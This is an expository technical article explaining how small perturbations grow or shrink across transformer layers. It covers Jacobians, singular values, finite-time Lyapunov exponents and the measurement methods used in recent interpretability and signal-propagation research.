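# How small perturbations grow or shrink across the layers of a transformer

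## Layers as time steps: perturbations, Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and its state between any two layers is a large collection of numbers. A slight change to those numbers at an early layer alters the input to every later layer, and by the last layer the difference may have grown many times over or almost vanished. The theory of dynamical systems, which studies quantities that evolve step by step under a rule, uses the Lyapunov exponent as a standard measure of such growth. We can apply it to a transformer by treating the layers as the steps.

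### The residual stream

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model keeps one vector for each token (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta), and this vector, followed from layer to layer, is the token's residual stream. A layer, or block, consists of two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from the tokens that came earlier in the text. The MLP sublayer (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither of them replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

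$$x \;\to\; x + F(\mathrm{norm}(x)).$$

Here $F$ is the attention or MLP computation, and norm rescales the vector to a standard length. The skip connection is the path that carries $x$ through unchanged. Engineers call the block pre-normalised because it applies norm before $F$ rather than after the addition.

This design does not reset the length of the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B the stream lengthens rapidly with depth while the updates lengthen more slowly, so it is harder for later layers to change the stream's direction. A perturbation can therefore grow in length but shrink relative to the stream's length, so absolute and relative exponents need separate treatment.

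Block $\ell$ receives the residual stream $x_\ell$ and adds $f_\ell(x_\ell)$ to it, so $x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$, and the layer number acts as time. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) explains that this formula results from solving a differential equation in steps of size one. In this analogy, the tokens are particles and attention is the force between them.

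A perturbation is the difference, at the same layer and token, between two runs of the model on the same text, one of them with a change to the stream. *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (2024) creates one by multiplying a single token's vector by $1-\varepsilon$ at the input, with $\varepsilon$ anywhere between almost zero and one, and compares the result with the unchanged run after every sublayer. Attention carries the change from that token to later ones.

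### The Jacobian and its singular values

If the input to a block changes by a small perturbation $\delta$, the output changes by $J\delta$, plus terms that become negligible as $\delta$ shrinks. The matrix $J$, called the block Jacobian, contains the derivative of each output number with respect to each input number. These derivatives depend on the input, so a different text gives a different matrix.

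The skip connection leaves a visible mark on it. A single sublayer has the Jacobian $I + J_F$, where the identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection and $J_F$ from the update. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write out what this does to the length of a perturbation:

$$\|(I+J_F)\delta\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + \|J_F\delta\|^2 + 2\,\delta^{\top} J_F\,\delta.$$

The last term can have either sign. The perturbation grows if the update responds along the perturbation's direction, and shrinks if the update responds in the opposite direction but not too strongly. When the response is small, the last term outweighs the squared one, so the direction of the response matters more than its size.

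The same matrix can stretch some perturbations and shrink others. The perturbations of length one form a sphere, which the matrix maps to an ellipsoid. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the matrix's singular values, and the largest of these is the most that the block can stretch any perturbation. For example, the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, so its singular values are 2 and ½. A block of width 4,096 has 4,096 singular values, usually some above one and some below, so whether it stretches or shrinks perturbations depends on which direction or average is used.

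Eigenvalues can understate how much a matrix stretches a vector. The matrix with rows $(0.5, 10)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, which suggests contraction, but it maps $(0,1)$ to $(10, 0.5)$, which is about ten times as long. This can happen only in non-normal matrices, which lack a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, found strong non-normality in the early blocks of trained language models, so eigenvalues can understate how much perturbations grow there.

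Because attention couples the tokens, the full Jacobian has a row and a column for every coordinate of every token. For a thousand tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, that is about four million rows and as many columns, and nobody stores a matrix that large. Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians by giving each block a context of one token, which leaves out everything that attention carries between tokens. Jaca and colleagues kept the tokens together but estimated only the largest singular value of the attention sublayer. They did this by applying the matrix and its transpose repeatedly to a random vector, which avoids constructing the matrix. Because the two procedures measure different things, their results are not interchangeable.

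Several blocks in a row need only the chain rule of calculus. The derivative of a composition is the product of the derivatives, so a small perturbation at layer $\ell$ arrives at layer $m$ as

$$\delta_m = J_{m-1} \cdots J_{\ell+1} J_\ell \,\delta_\ell .$$

The cumulative Jacobian is the product of the blocks' Jacobians. Its largest singular value cannot exceed the product of the blocks' largest singular values, and it may be far smaller. For example, if $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12, 2)$ follows $\mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$, each matrix doubles one direction and halves the other, so their product is the identity. Growth over many layers depends on whether each block stretches the same directions as the block before it, which the blocks' largest singular values don't capture.

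### Lyapunov exponents with and without a limit

The textbook setting is a single map that one applies over and over. Take $x \to 2x \bmod 1$: double a number between 0 and 1 and drop the whole part. Two starting points a millionth apart are two millionths apart after one step, and after about twenty steps the gap is as wide as the interval and has no room left to grow. To get a rate that this ceiling does not spoil, one takes an infinitesimal perturbation first and lets the number of steps $T$ go to infinity afterwards:

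$$\lambda = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln \frac{\|\delta_T\|}{\|\delta_0\|}.$$

The Lyapunov exponent is $\lambda = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per step for the doubling map and $-0.69$ for the halving map $x \to x/2$. Adding a constant, $x \to x + a \bmod 1$, leaves every gap unchanged, so its exponent is zero. A system with several dimensions has as many exponents as dimensions, but "the" Lyapunov exponent usually means the largest, because almost any perturbation has some component along the fastest-growing direction, and that component eventually dominates.

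A system is ordered if its Lyapunov exponent is negative, so that small perturbations shrink exponentially, chaotic if the exponent is positive, so that they grow exponentially, and marginal if it is zero. Perturbations can still change length in a marginal system. For example, one that grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$ has exponent zero, because $(\ln T)/T$ goes to zero as $T$ increases.

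Chaos in the textbook sense also requires the state to stay bounded. The map $x \to 2x$, without the mod 1, separates neighbouring points as fast as the doubling map, but it is not chaotic. The state doubles along with the gap, so the gap stays a constant fraction of the state. A residual stream whose norm grows from layer to layer is partly in this situation.

A transformer departs from the textbook in two respects. Every block has its own weights, so each step applies a different map (dynamicists call such a system non-autonomous). And the steps soon run out. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, have 32 blocks and Google's Gemma 4 E4B has 42; Farid puts the usual range at 6 to about 100. There is no limit at infinite time to take. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, draw the consequence and work only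 with finite-time Lyapunov exponents,

$$\chi_i(T) = \frac{1}{T} \ln s_i(T),$$

where $s_i(T)$ is the $i$-th singular value of the cumulative Jacobian over $T$ layers. At $T=1$ this reduces to what *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls the local exponent of a single layer.

The finite-time exponent is easy to compute, but it is also easy to read too much into. Its value means little without the number of blocks it covers, since tenfold growth gives 0.07 per block over 32 blocks and 0.29 over 8. It also doesn't distinguish exponential growth from slower kinds. A perturbation that grows in proportion to depth, and is 32 times longer after 32 blocks, has a finite-time exponent of 0.11, the same as one that grows by 11 per cent at every block. Telling the two apart requires looking at how the perturbation's length changes from layer to layer.

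Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, trained fully connected networks, without attention or skip connections, to sort points in a plane into two classes. In narrow, deep networks the largest exponent varied strongly with the input, and was high along a ridge that followed the boundary between the classes and lower away from it. As they added layers, the total stretching on the ridge, $L\chi_1$ for a network of $L$ layers, levelled off, because the trained networks turned a small step across the boundary into an output difference of about one and further stretching served no purpose. The exponent per layer therefore fell roughly as $1/L$, while the stretching over the whole network stayed large. If transformers behave at all similarly, a positive exponent over 32 trained blocks doesn't predict what a 33rd would do, and the regime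 names describe only the trend across the existing layers.

The classical Lyapunov exponent applies when a model repeats one layer. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) studies a small language model that applies the same self-attention layer repeatedly, and reports a largest exponent of about 0.20 per pass, which indicates mild chaos. This value describes an iterated map and does not carry over to a stack of different blocks.

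### Two runs, two tokens, two texts

Papers on transformers use "convergence", "divergence" and "chaos" for three different comparisons. The first compares a perturbed run with the unperturbed run and follows the difference at one token through the layers. Perturbation growth over depth, the subject here, refers only to this comparison.

One can also compare two tokens within a single run, such as the vectors for "cat" and "mat" in one sentence. Attention averages over tokens and can pull their vectors towards a common direction, an effect known as rank collapse. Tokens can converge in this way even while perturbations grow. For example, if each layer holds one number per token and replaces it with twice the average over all tokens, modulo 1, the tokens are identical after one layer. A small change to their shared number then doubles at every further layer, so changed and unchanged runs separate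 at the rate of the doubling map.

The similarity of tokens still affects perturbation growth. Attention can enlarge a perturbation by shifting weight from some tokens to others. If all the token vectors are the same, every weighted average of them is also the same, so shifting the weights has no effect.

Perturbations can also be followed over generated text. A language model generates text by choosing a token, appending it to the context and running all the layers again, and a slight change to the prompt may make two such texts diverge. Jaca and colleagues call the path over generated tokens horizontal and the path over layers vertical, while Farid describes them as separate clocks. In the horizontal direction, Jaca and colleagues typically saw two runs choose the same tokens for a while, differing only in their hidden states, until one token choice differed and the texts abruptly diverged.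 No such discrete choice occurs between layers, so an exponent for generated text is not evidence about growth over depth.

### Why linear explanations depend on the growth rate

Several interpretability methods replace many blocks with one linear map, because linear maps are the easiest part of a neural network to understand. One example is the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026. It averages the cumulative Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one over many texts and token positions, applies the average to a residual stream vector, and uses the model's output matrix to translate the result into words. Ostrow and colleagues point out that a Jacobian describes the model only near the input used to compute it, and that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any of them. They also show that the lens responds to a direction in proportion to the product of three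 factors: how much a perturbation along that direction grows by the last layer, how steady the response is across token positions, and how similar it is across contexts.

Other methods keep one linear map per block and multiply the maps together. Each map is slightly wrong, and its error perturbs the residual stream. Later blocks stretch or shrink this error like any other perturbation. An error made thirty blocks before the end grows about twentyfold if the exponent is 0.1 per block, and shrinks to about a twentieth of its size if the exponent is −0.1.

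## Ways to measure how much a perturbation grows

An exponent of 0.1 per block may describe the fastest-growing perturbation, a random one, or a particular one that matters for some purpose. The exponents for these perturbations can have opposite signs. For example, if a block of width 4,096 had a Jacobian with one singular value of 100 and 4,095 singular values of ½, a perturbation along the first right singular vector would grow by a factor of 100, while a perturbation along any of the others would shrink by half.

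### Worst, random and chosen directions

The largest singular value is the growth of the perturbation that the matrix stretches most:

$$\sigma_{\max}(J) = \max_{\delta \neq 0} \frac{\|J\delta\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

The largest singular value of the example matrix is 100. No small perturbation can grow by a larger factor, so this is the number to use for a guarantee. It doesn't measure growth in the other directions, and would still be 100 if the remaining singular values were all 0 or all 99.

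For a random direction, let $\delta$ have length one and be equally likely to point anywhere. On average, $1/d$ of its squared length then lies along each of the $d$ axes that the matrix stretches by $s_1, \dots, s_d$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i^2 = \frac{\|J\|_F^2}{d},$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. Jaca and colleagues use this quantity, the mean squared stretching, and read values above one as net expansion. It refers to squared lengths, so its logarithm has to be halved before a comparison with other exponents. The example matrix gives 2.69, or a root-mean-square growth in length of about 1.64. An exact value requires all the entries of $J$, but a handful of random vectors sent through the matrix gives a decent estimate. Theorists of random networks average the same quantity over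 the weights as well and call the result the APJN (averaged partial Jacobian norm).

The mean squared stretching can be the same whether one singular value is huge or thousands are moderate. Multiplying the means of individual layers also doesn't give the mean across all of them, because a perturbation that has passed through one block no longer points in a random direction. For example, the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2,\tfrac12)$ has a mean squared stretching of 2.125. Applying it twice gives 8.03, well above $2.125^2 \approx 4.52$, while replacing the second copy with $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,2)$ gives 1. The mean over several layers therefore has to be computed from the cumulative Jacobian.

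If the perturbation $v$ is known, such as the error of some approximation, the natural measure is its own growth, $\|Jv\|/\|v\|$. For the example matrix, this is ½ along every axis but one. The three measures of the same matrix therefore have logarithms of 4.6, 0.49 and −0.69.

Fernando and Guitchounts apply this last measure to single coordinates, where the length of the Jacobian's $i$-th column is the growth of a perturbation to coordinate $i$ alone. Ostrow and colleagues apply it to arbitrary directions. They average the growth of $v$ over contexts and over the distance between input and output token, take the logarithm and divide by the number of layers to get an effective exponent for that direction. The growth rate in one direction gives no information about other directions. A block also usually turns $v$ as well as stretching it, so the next block acts on $Jv$, which may grow at a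 very different rate from $v$.

### Power iteration without the matrix

For a context of 1,000 tokens at width 4,096, the Jacobian of one attention sublayer would take up about 67 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Power iteration finds its largest singular value while storing only a few vectors of 16 megabytes each. It alternates between two operations that standard automatic differentiation software provides. A Jacobian-vector product computes $Jv$ by carrying a perturbation forward through the layer alongside the activations. A vector-Jacobian product computes $J^{\top}u$ by backpropagation, starting from $u$ instead of the gradient of a loss.

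1. Draw a random $v$ with one number for every coordinate of every token, and scale it to length one.
2. Compute $u = Jv$ with a Jacobian-vector product.
3. Compute $w = J^{\top}u$ with a vector-Jacobian product.
4. Replace $v$ by $w/\|w\|$ and go back to step 2.
5. After the last round, take $\|Jv\|$ as the estimate of $\sigma_{\max}$.

Each round applies $J^{\top}J$, which multiplies the component of $v$ along the $i$-th axis by $s_i^2$. In the example matrix, one round multiplies the component along the strongest axis by 10,000 and all the others by ¼, so the search converges almost immediately. It takes longer if the top singular values are close together. When the second is 99 per cent of the first, ten rounds reduce the ratio of the second component to the first to only 82 per cent of its starting value.

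The estimate can only be too low, because the matrix stretches no unit vector by more than $\sigma_{\max}$. Jaca and colleagues run 50 rounds and Farid runs 10. Farid ran into the problem of top values that are close together with a different matrix, that of the second derivatives of a training loss. For that matrix, power iteration put the largest eigenvalue 2 to 7 per cent above a reference threshold, while a more exact solver put it 5 to 14 per cent above. An error of this size is harmless when measuring growth over many layers, because a factor of 1.07 over 32 layers changes the exponent by only 0.002 per layer.

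The same steps work for any number of consecutive blocks, since both products can be computed through all of them. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) uses the procedure during training to keep the largest singular value of an entire network small. It also points out that backpropagation alone is enough to compute both products. The map from $u$ to $J^{\top}u$ is linear, and differentiating it gives products with $J$.

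### Two runs instead of a derivative

One can also skip derivatives and run the model twice, once with the perturbation $\delta$ and once without. The growth is then

$$\frac{\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|}{\|\delta\|},$$

where $f$ stands for the blocks in between. This costs two forward passes and gives the growth at every layer along the way. For very small $\delta$ it equals the growth of a chosen direction, and for larger $\delta$ it includes the effects of the model's curvature, which no Jacobian contains. Those effects are an error for someone who wants the Jacobian and the whole point for someone who wants to know what a real disturbance does.

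A finite difference should come with a check on the size of $\delta$. If halving the perturbation halves the response, the model is behaving linearly. Jaca and colleagues varied the perturbation's size and found that the response in the middle layers grew as that size to the power $0.993 \pm 0.007$, so their perturbations were in the linear range. Below a certain size, the response stopped shrinking because 16-bit numbers have limited precision.

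Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, introduced a measure of this family, the quasi-Lyapunov exponent. Let $X_m$ be the residual streams of all tokens after block $m$. Add a perturbation $\delta_m$ to them, and let $\delta_n$ be the difference that it causes after a later block $n$. Then

$$\lambda_{m,n} = \lim_{\|\delta_m\|\to 0} \frac{\ln\|\delta_n\| - \ln\|\delta_m\|}{n-m}.$$

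The prefix "quasi" is there because the blocks differ from each other and there are finitely many. As defined, the quantity measures the growth of a chosen direction as a finite-time exponent. The formula does not maximise over $\delta_m$, so the value depends on which perturbation the experimenter picks and is not the largest singular value.

A variant of the definition uses $\delta_m = kX_m$, which adds the same small percentage to every number. This direction is unusual because normalisation undoes any rescaling of the stream. The next attention sublayer therefore computes the same update in both runs, and the skip connection passes $kX_m$ on unchanged, so the variant shows zero growth across that sublayer whatever the weights are.

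In practice, Li and colleagues computed yet another quantity. In Qwen2-14B, a model with 40 layers and a width of 5,120, they changed one coordinate of one token by 0.01, ran one more layer, and took the logarithm of the ratio of output change to input change separately for each number in the output. They labelled positions with positive values divergent and the rest convergent. Each value estimates $\ln|J_{ij}|$, the logarithm of the absolute value of a single entry of the Jacobian. A positive value implies that the perturbation became longer, but even if every value is negative, the perturbation may not have shrunk. For example, a rotation that spreads the change evenly over 5,120 coordinates preserves its length, but each coordinate then differs by only 1/72 of the original change, so every logarithm is about −4.3.

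### Why eigenvalues mislead

Eigenvalues seem an obvious alternative, since they determine whether repeated application of a matrix makes vectors explode or vanish. They do so only in the long run. The non-normal matrix from the previous section has the powers

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^n = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5^n & 10\,n\,0.5^{\,n-1} \\ 0 & 0.5^n \end{pmatrix}.$$

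The diagonal entries halve at every step, as the eigenvalues of 0.5 suggest. The off-diagonal entry is 10, 10 and 7.5 for $n = 1, 2, 3$, and falls to about 0.2 by $n = 10$. A perturbation along the second coordinate falls below its original length only at the eighth step. Mathematicians call this temporary growth transient amplification. In a model with a few dozen blocks, it may account for most of what happens to a perturbation.

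Eigenvalues are an even worse guide to growth when the matrices differ, as they do in a transformer. The transpose $A^{\top}$ also has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue. But if a block with Jacobian $A^{\top}$ follows a block with Jacobian $A$, the product $A^{\top}A$ has an eigenvalue of about 100.5, so the two blocks together can stretch a perturbation a hundredfold. This can't happen with normal matrices, because their singular values equal the absolute values of their eigenvalues.

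Fernando and Guitchounts measure how far a Jacobian is from normal by the Henrici departure,

$$\frac{\sqrt{\|J\|_F^2 - \sum_i |\lambda_i|^2}}{\|J\|_F},$$

in which $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. It is 0 for a normal matrix and approaches 1 when the eigenvalues account for almost none of the matrix's entries. For $A$ it is 0.998.

Eigenvalues are still useful because they describe rotation, which singular values discard. A pair of complex eigenvalues $re^{\pm i\theta}$ means that, up to a change of coordinates, the matrix rotates some plane by the angle $\theta$ and scales it by $r$. The identity and a quarter turn have the same singular values but different eigenvalues. Eigenvalues therefore help describe what kind of map a block is, but the number above one in magnitude isn't the number of growing perturbations.

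### The full spectrum by repeated QR decomposition

The measures so far follow one perturbation at a time or average over all of them. A full set of finite-time exponents requires every singular value of the cumulative Jacobian, but computing that matrix by multiplying the layer Jacobians together is numerically unsafe. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) notes that such a product rapidly becomes ill-conditioned, so its largest and smallest singular values differ too much for the computer to represent both accurately. If the fastest-growing direction has an exponent of 0.5 per layer and the fastest-shrinking has −0.5, their singular values differ by a factor of about $10^{14}$ after 32 layers, while single-precision numbers have only about seven digits.

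The standard remedy is to carry a set of perpendicular vectors through the layers and straighten them up regularly. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, set out the procedure for recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at every time step. Start with perpendicular vectors of length one, as the columns of a matrix $Q_0$. Multiply them by the first Jacobian, which makes them lean towards the directions of strongest growth. Then use a QR decomposition to write the result as

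$$J_\ell\, Q_\ell = Q_{\ell+1} R_{\ell+1},$$

where the columns of $Q_{\ell+1}$ are again perpendicular and of length one, and $R_{\ell+1}$ has zeros below its diagonal and positive numbers on it. Continue with $Q_{\ell+1}$ at the next layer. The first diagonal entry of $R_{\ell+1}$ is the growth of the first vector, and the second is the growth of the second vector after removal of the part that leans along the first. Over $T$ steps, the $i$-th exponent is the average

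$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{T} \ln (R_\ell)_{ii}.$$

*Gradient Flossing* (2023) describes one step geometrically. The Jacobian shears a cube into a slanted box, and the QR decomposition replaces it with an upright box of the same volume. The decomposition isn't needed after every step, as long as the vectors don't become nearly parallel in between.

*Chaotic Dynamics and Fractal Geometry in Ring Lattice Systems* (2024) states that computing all the exponents takes on the order of $n^3$ operations per step for $n$ dimensions, and that the decomposition is hard to parallelize. For one token of width 4,096, that is about $7 \times 10^{10}$ operations per layer, which is feasible. For 1,000 tokens, it is a billion times as many, so only the top few exponents are practical to compute.

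A further difficulty is that transformers have few layers, which more computing power does not change. The averages converge to the exponents only after the vectors have settled into the right directions, so Engelken and colleagues discard an initial stretch of the run. Recurrent networks can run for more steps. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) uses 100 per input sequence and averages the results over ten sequences. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026), which studies an idealised attention model, lets the model settle for thousands of layers before measuring over thousands more. A language model with 32 blocks has too few layers for this, so the result depends on the starting vectors.

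The matrix $A$ shows how large the error can be. If $Q_0$ is the identity, then $AQ_0 = A$ is already triangular, so $R = A$ and $Q$ remains the identity. The procedure then gives $\ln 0.5$ for both exponents at every step, although the singular values of $A$ are 10.02 and 0.025. With $(0,1)$ as the first starting vector, the first step gives growth factors of 10.01 and 0.025. For a short stack, it is therefore better to multiply the $R$ matrices together and compute the singular values of their product. If $Q_0$ has a full set of columns, these equal the singular values of the cumulative Jacobian, and rounding mainly affects the small ones.

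A long list of singular values is hard to compare between models, so Fernando and Guitchounts condense it into an effective rank:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $k$. Effective rank depends only on each singular value's share of the total, so doubling every singular value leaves it unchanged. This dependence on shares also makes it easy to over-interpret. The example matrix with singular values of 100 and ½ has an effective rank of about 3, even though it erases no directions and keeps half the length along 4,095 of them.

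### The coherence ratio

Farid compares the growth over the whole stack with the growth that the blocks would produce if each one stretched the same perturbation as much as it could:

$$\kappa = \frac{\ln \sigma_{\max}(J_L \cdots J_2 J_1)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln \sigma_{\max}(J_\ell)}.$$

By the bound on products from the previous section, $\kappa$ cannot exceed one as long as the denominator is positive. It equals one if each block turns its most stretched perturbation into exactly the direction that the next block stretches most. Ten blocks that can each double a perturbation could produce 1,024-fold growth together. If the most they achieve is eightfold, $\kappa$ is 0.3. (Fernando and Guitchounts use the letter $\kappa$ for something else, the ratio of a matrix's largest to its smallest singular value.)

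A low $\kappa$ means that the blocks' most stretched directions do not line up, but perturbations can still grow a lot. For example, 32 blocks with largest singular values of 10 and a $\kappa$ of 0.2 can stretch a perturbation by a factor of 2.5 million. Unrelated blocks also generally have a nonzero $\kappa$. If a random rotation separated each block from the next, the exponent over many blocks would approach the average logarithm of one block's growth over random directions. For the example matrix, this average is about 0.17. The 0.49 above is higher because it averages squared lengths before taking the logarithm, which gives extra weight to the few directions that grow a lot. For copies of that matrix separated by random rotations, $\kappa$ would therefore be near 0.17/4.6, or about 0.04.

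Fernando and Guitchounts test the alignment between consecutive blocks directly, by computing the overlap between the 64 output directions that one block stretches most and the 64 input directions that the next block stretches most. Complete overlap scores 1, and random directions at width 4,096 score 0.016.

### Absolute and relative exponents

All of these measures compare the perturbation with its own earlier length. The residual stream changes length too, and this can reverse the result. Suppose that over 32 layers the stream's length grows from 10 to 1,000 while a perturbation grows from 0.1 to 2. The absolute exponent is

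$$\frac{1}{32}\ln\frac{2}{0.1} \approx +0.094$$

per layer. The relative exponent subtracts the growth of the stream:

$$\frac{1}{32}\left(\ln\frac{2}{0.1} - \ln\frac{1000}{10}\right) \approx -0.050.$$

The perturbation has become twenty times longer but has shrunk from 1 per cent of the stream's length to 0.2 per cent, so the run looks chaotic by the absolute exponent and ordered by the relative one. Farid uses a relative exponent for single blocks, $\ln\sigma_{\max}(J_\ell) - \ln(\|x_{\ell+1}\|/\|x_\ell\|)$, which subtracts the stream's log growth from the perturbation's log growth in the direction the block amplifies most.

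The relative exponent is usually the better guide to a perturbation's effect on later blocks, because each block normalises the stream before using it. A perturbation perpendicular to the stream rotates it by an angle that, in radians, is about the perturbation's relative size. In the example, that angle falls from 0.01 to 0.002. The absolute exponent is better when measuring a vector in the stream's own units, such as the error in a predicted residual stream.

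The correction for the stream's growth can be large. In Qwen2-14B, Li and colleagues found that the stream's length grew at a rate of about 0.27 per layer over the first ten layers, so a perturbation there has to grow at least that fast to keep its relative size. They also found that the vectors of a few tokens, including the first two, jumped in length at particular layers. If one length is computed for the whole context, these tokens can dominate it, and the relative exponent depends on them more than on the token under study. Neither exponent distinguishes a perturbation that changes the stream's direction from one that only lengthens the stream, though normalisation removes the second kind.

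### Choices that change the result

Two studies can use the same formula and get different values because they apply it to different functions. Fernando and Guitchounts use one-token contexts, where the token can attend only to itself, so the attention weights can't change. If one token's part is instead extracted from the Jacobian of the full context, it includes the effect of the perturbation on the attention weights for the other tokens.

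Jaca and colleagues found that the largest singular value of the attention computation also grows with context length, roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. Part of the reason may be that this value measures the combined change across all tokens. If a change to one early token alters 100 later tokens by equal amounts, the total perturbation is ten times as large as the change at any one of them. Farid's contexts have 16 tokens. By the square-root rule, the same attention sublayer would have a value ten times as large with a context of 1,600 tokens, but that increase would be little evidence of how much a perturbation grows at a typical token.

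Then there is the question of where to stop. Farid measures the stream before the model's final normalisation. That operation has the Jacobian

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\|x\|}\left(I - \frac{xx^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\right),$$

leaving out the learned scale factors: it deletes the part of a perturbation that lies along the stream and divides the rest by the stream's length. In the numerical example, with a width of 4,096 and a perturbation at right angles to the stream, including it reduces the final length from 2 to 0.128. The absolute exponent drops from +0.094 to +0.008. If the starting point is normalised in the same way, the result is −0.050, the relative exponent.

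Finally, a study that covers many texts has to average something. Averaging the Jacobians and then measuring the result can hide growth that occurs in every single text. If half the texts have the Jacobian $2I$ and half have $-2I$, every perturbation doubles in every text, but the average Jacobian is zero. Ostrow and colleagues quantify the loss for a direction $v$ by the ratio

$$\rho_c(v) = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}_c\, G_c v\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\,\|G_c v\|},$$

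where $G_c$ is the Jacobian for context $c$, already averaged over later token positions. The ratio is 1 if all contexts respond identically and 0 if their responses cancel. Fernando and Guitchounts compute singular values for each of their 1,000 texts separately but eigenvalues from the average Jacobian, so the two sets of numbers describe different matrices. Multiplying average Jacobians across layers adds a further error. If the sign in the example is the same at two successive blocks, each text's product is $4I$, while the product of the averages is still zero.

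Averaging growth factors avoids the cancellation, but the result depends on whether the average is taken before or after the logarithm. If a perturbation halves in nine texts and grows a hundredfold in the tenth, the logarithm of the average growth factor is +2.35 because of the one extreme text, while the average of the logarithms is −0.16.

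## Order and chaos in networks with random weights

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, so probability theory can predict how much a perturbation grows without running the network. Signal propagation theory assumes layers so wide that random fluctuations average out, and tracks how lengths, angles and gradients change from layer to layer. Plain networks have a sharp boundary between order and chaos. Skip connections and normalisation, which standard transformers have, put a network close to that boundary whatever the size of its weights.

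### The length map and the stretch factor

The simplest case is a fully connected network without attention, skip connections or normalisation. Layer $\ell$ computes

$$h^{\ell} = W^{\ell}\,\phi(h^{\ell-1}) + b^{\ell},$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function, such as tanh, that acts on each number separately. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the width, and the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$. Dividing by $N$ keeps the sum over $N$ inputs at a size that doesn't depend on the width.

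Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, track the squared length per coordinate, $q^\ell = \frac1N\sum_i (h_i^\ell)^2$. Each $h_i^\ell$ is a sum of many independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian, and its variance is $\sigma_w^2$ times the average of $\phi^2$ in the layer below, plus $\sigma_b^2$. The numbers in the layer below are Gaussian too, with variance $q^{\ell-1}$. This gives the length map

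$$q^{\ell} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^{\ell-1}}\,z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian number. For tanh, the map has a stable fixed point $q^*$, which the length often reaches within four layers.

A perturbation $\delta$ passes through the layer's Jacobian, whose entries are $W_{ij}\,\phi'(h_j)$. In the squared length of $J\delta$, products of two different weights average to zero, and only the squares remain:

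$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2} = \chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\big].$$

The stretch factor $\chi_1$ is the mean factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small perturbation. These means can't be multiplied across layers in general, but they can be here because the next layer's weights are independent of the perturbation and their distribution is the same in every direction. After $\ell$ layers the squared length has changed by a factor of $\chi_1^{\ell}$, so the exponent is $\tfrac12\ln\chi_1$ per layer. The network is ordered if $\chi_1<1$ and chaotic if $\chi_1>1$. The exponent is the same whether the perturbation's length is measured absolutely or relative to the length of $h$, because the length of $h$ has settled at its fixed point.

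$\chi_1$ also determines whether two different inputs converge or separate. Let $c$ be the correlation between their vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Their squared distance per coordinate is then $2q^*(1-c)$. Identical vectors stay identical, so $c=1$ is a fixed point, and near it each layer multiplies $1-c$ by $\chi_1$. In the ordered phase, all inputs therefore converge to the same vector. In the chaotic phase, even nearly identical inputs separate until their correlation settles at a value $c^*$ below one. The gap in the doubling map similarly stops growing once it has filled the interval.

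### Three tanh networks

For example, at $q=1$, the average of $\tanh^2(z)$ is 0.394 and the average of $\tanh'(z)^2$ is 0.464. The fixed point is therefore $q^*=1$ when $\sigma_b^2 = 1 - 0.394\,\sigma_w^2$, and the stretch factor is then $\chi_1 = 0.464\,\sigma_w^2$.

| | $\sigma_w^2$ | $\sigma_b^2$ | $\chi_1$ | Exponent per layer | Growth in length over 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 2.00 | 0.211 | 0.929 | −0.037 | 0.31 |
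| Boundary | 2.15 | 0.151 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chaotic | 2.50 | 0.014 | 1.161 | +0.075 | 10.9 |

All three networks have vectors of the same length, so someone who monitored only lengths could not tell them apart. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that $q^*$ generally shows no sign of the transition unless the biases are zero, in which case it vanishes throughout the ordered phase.

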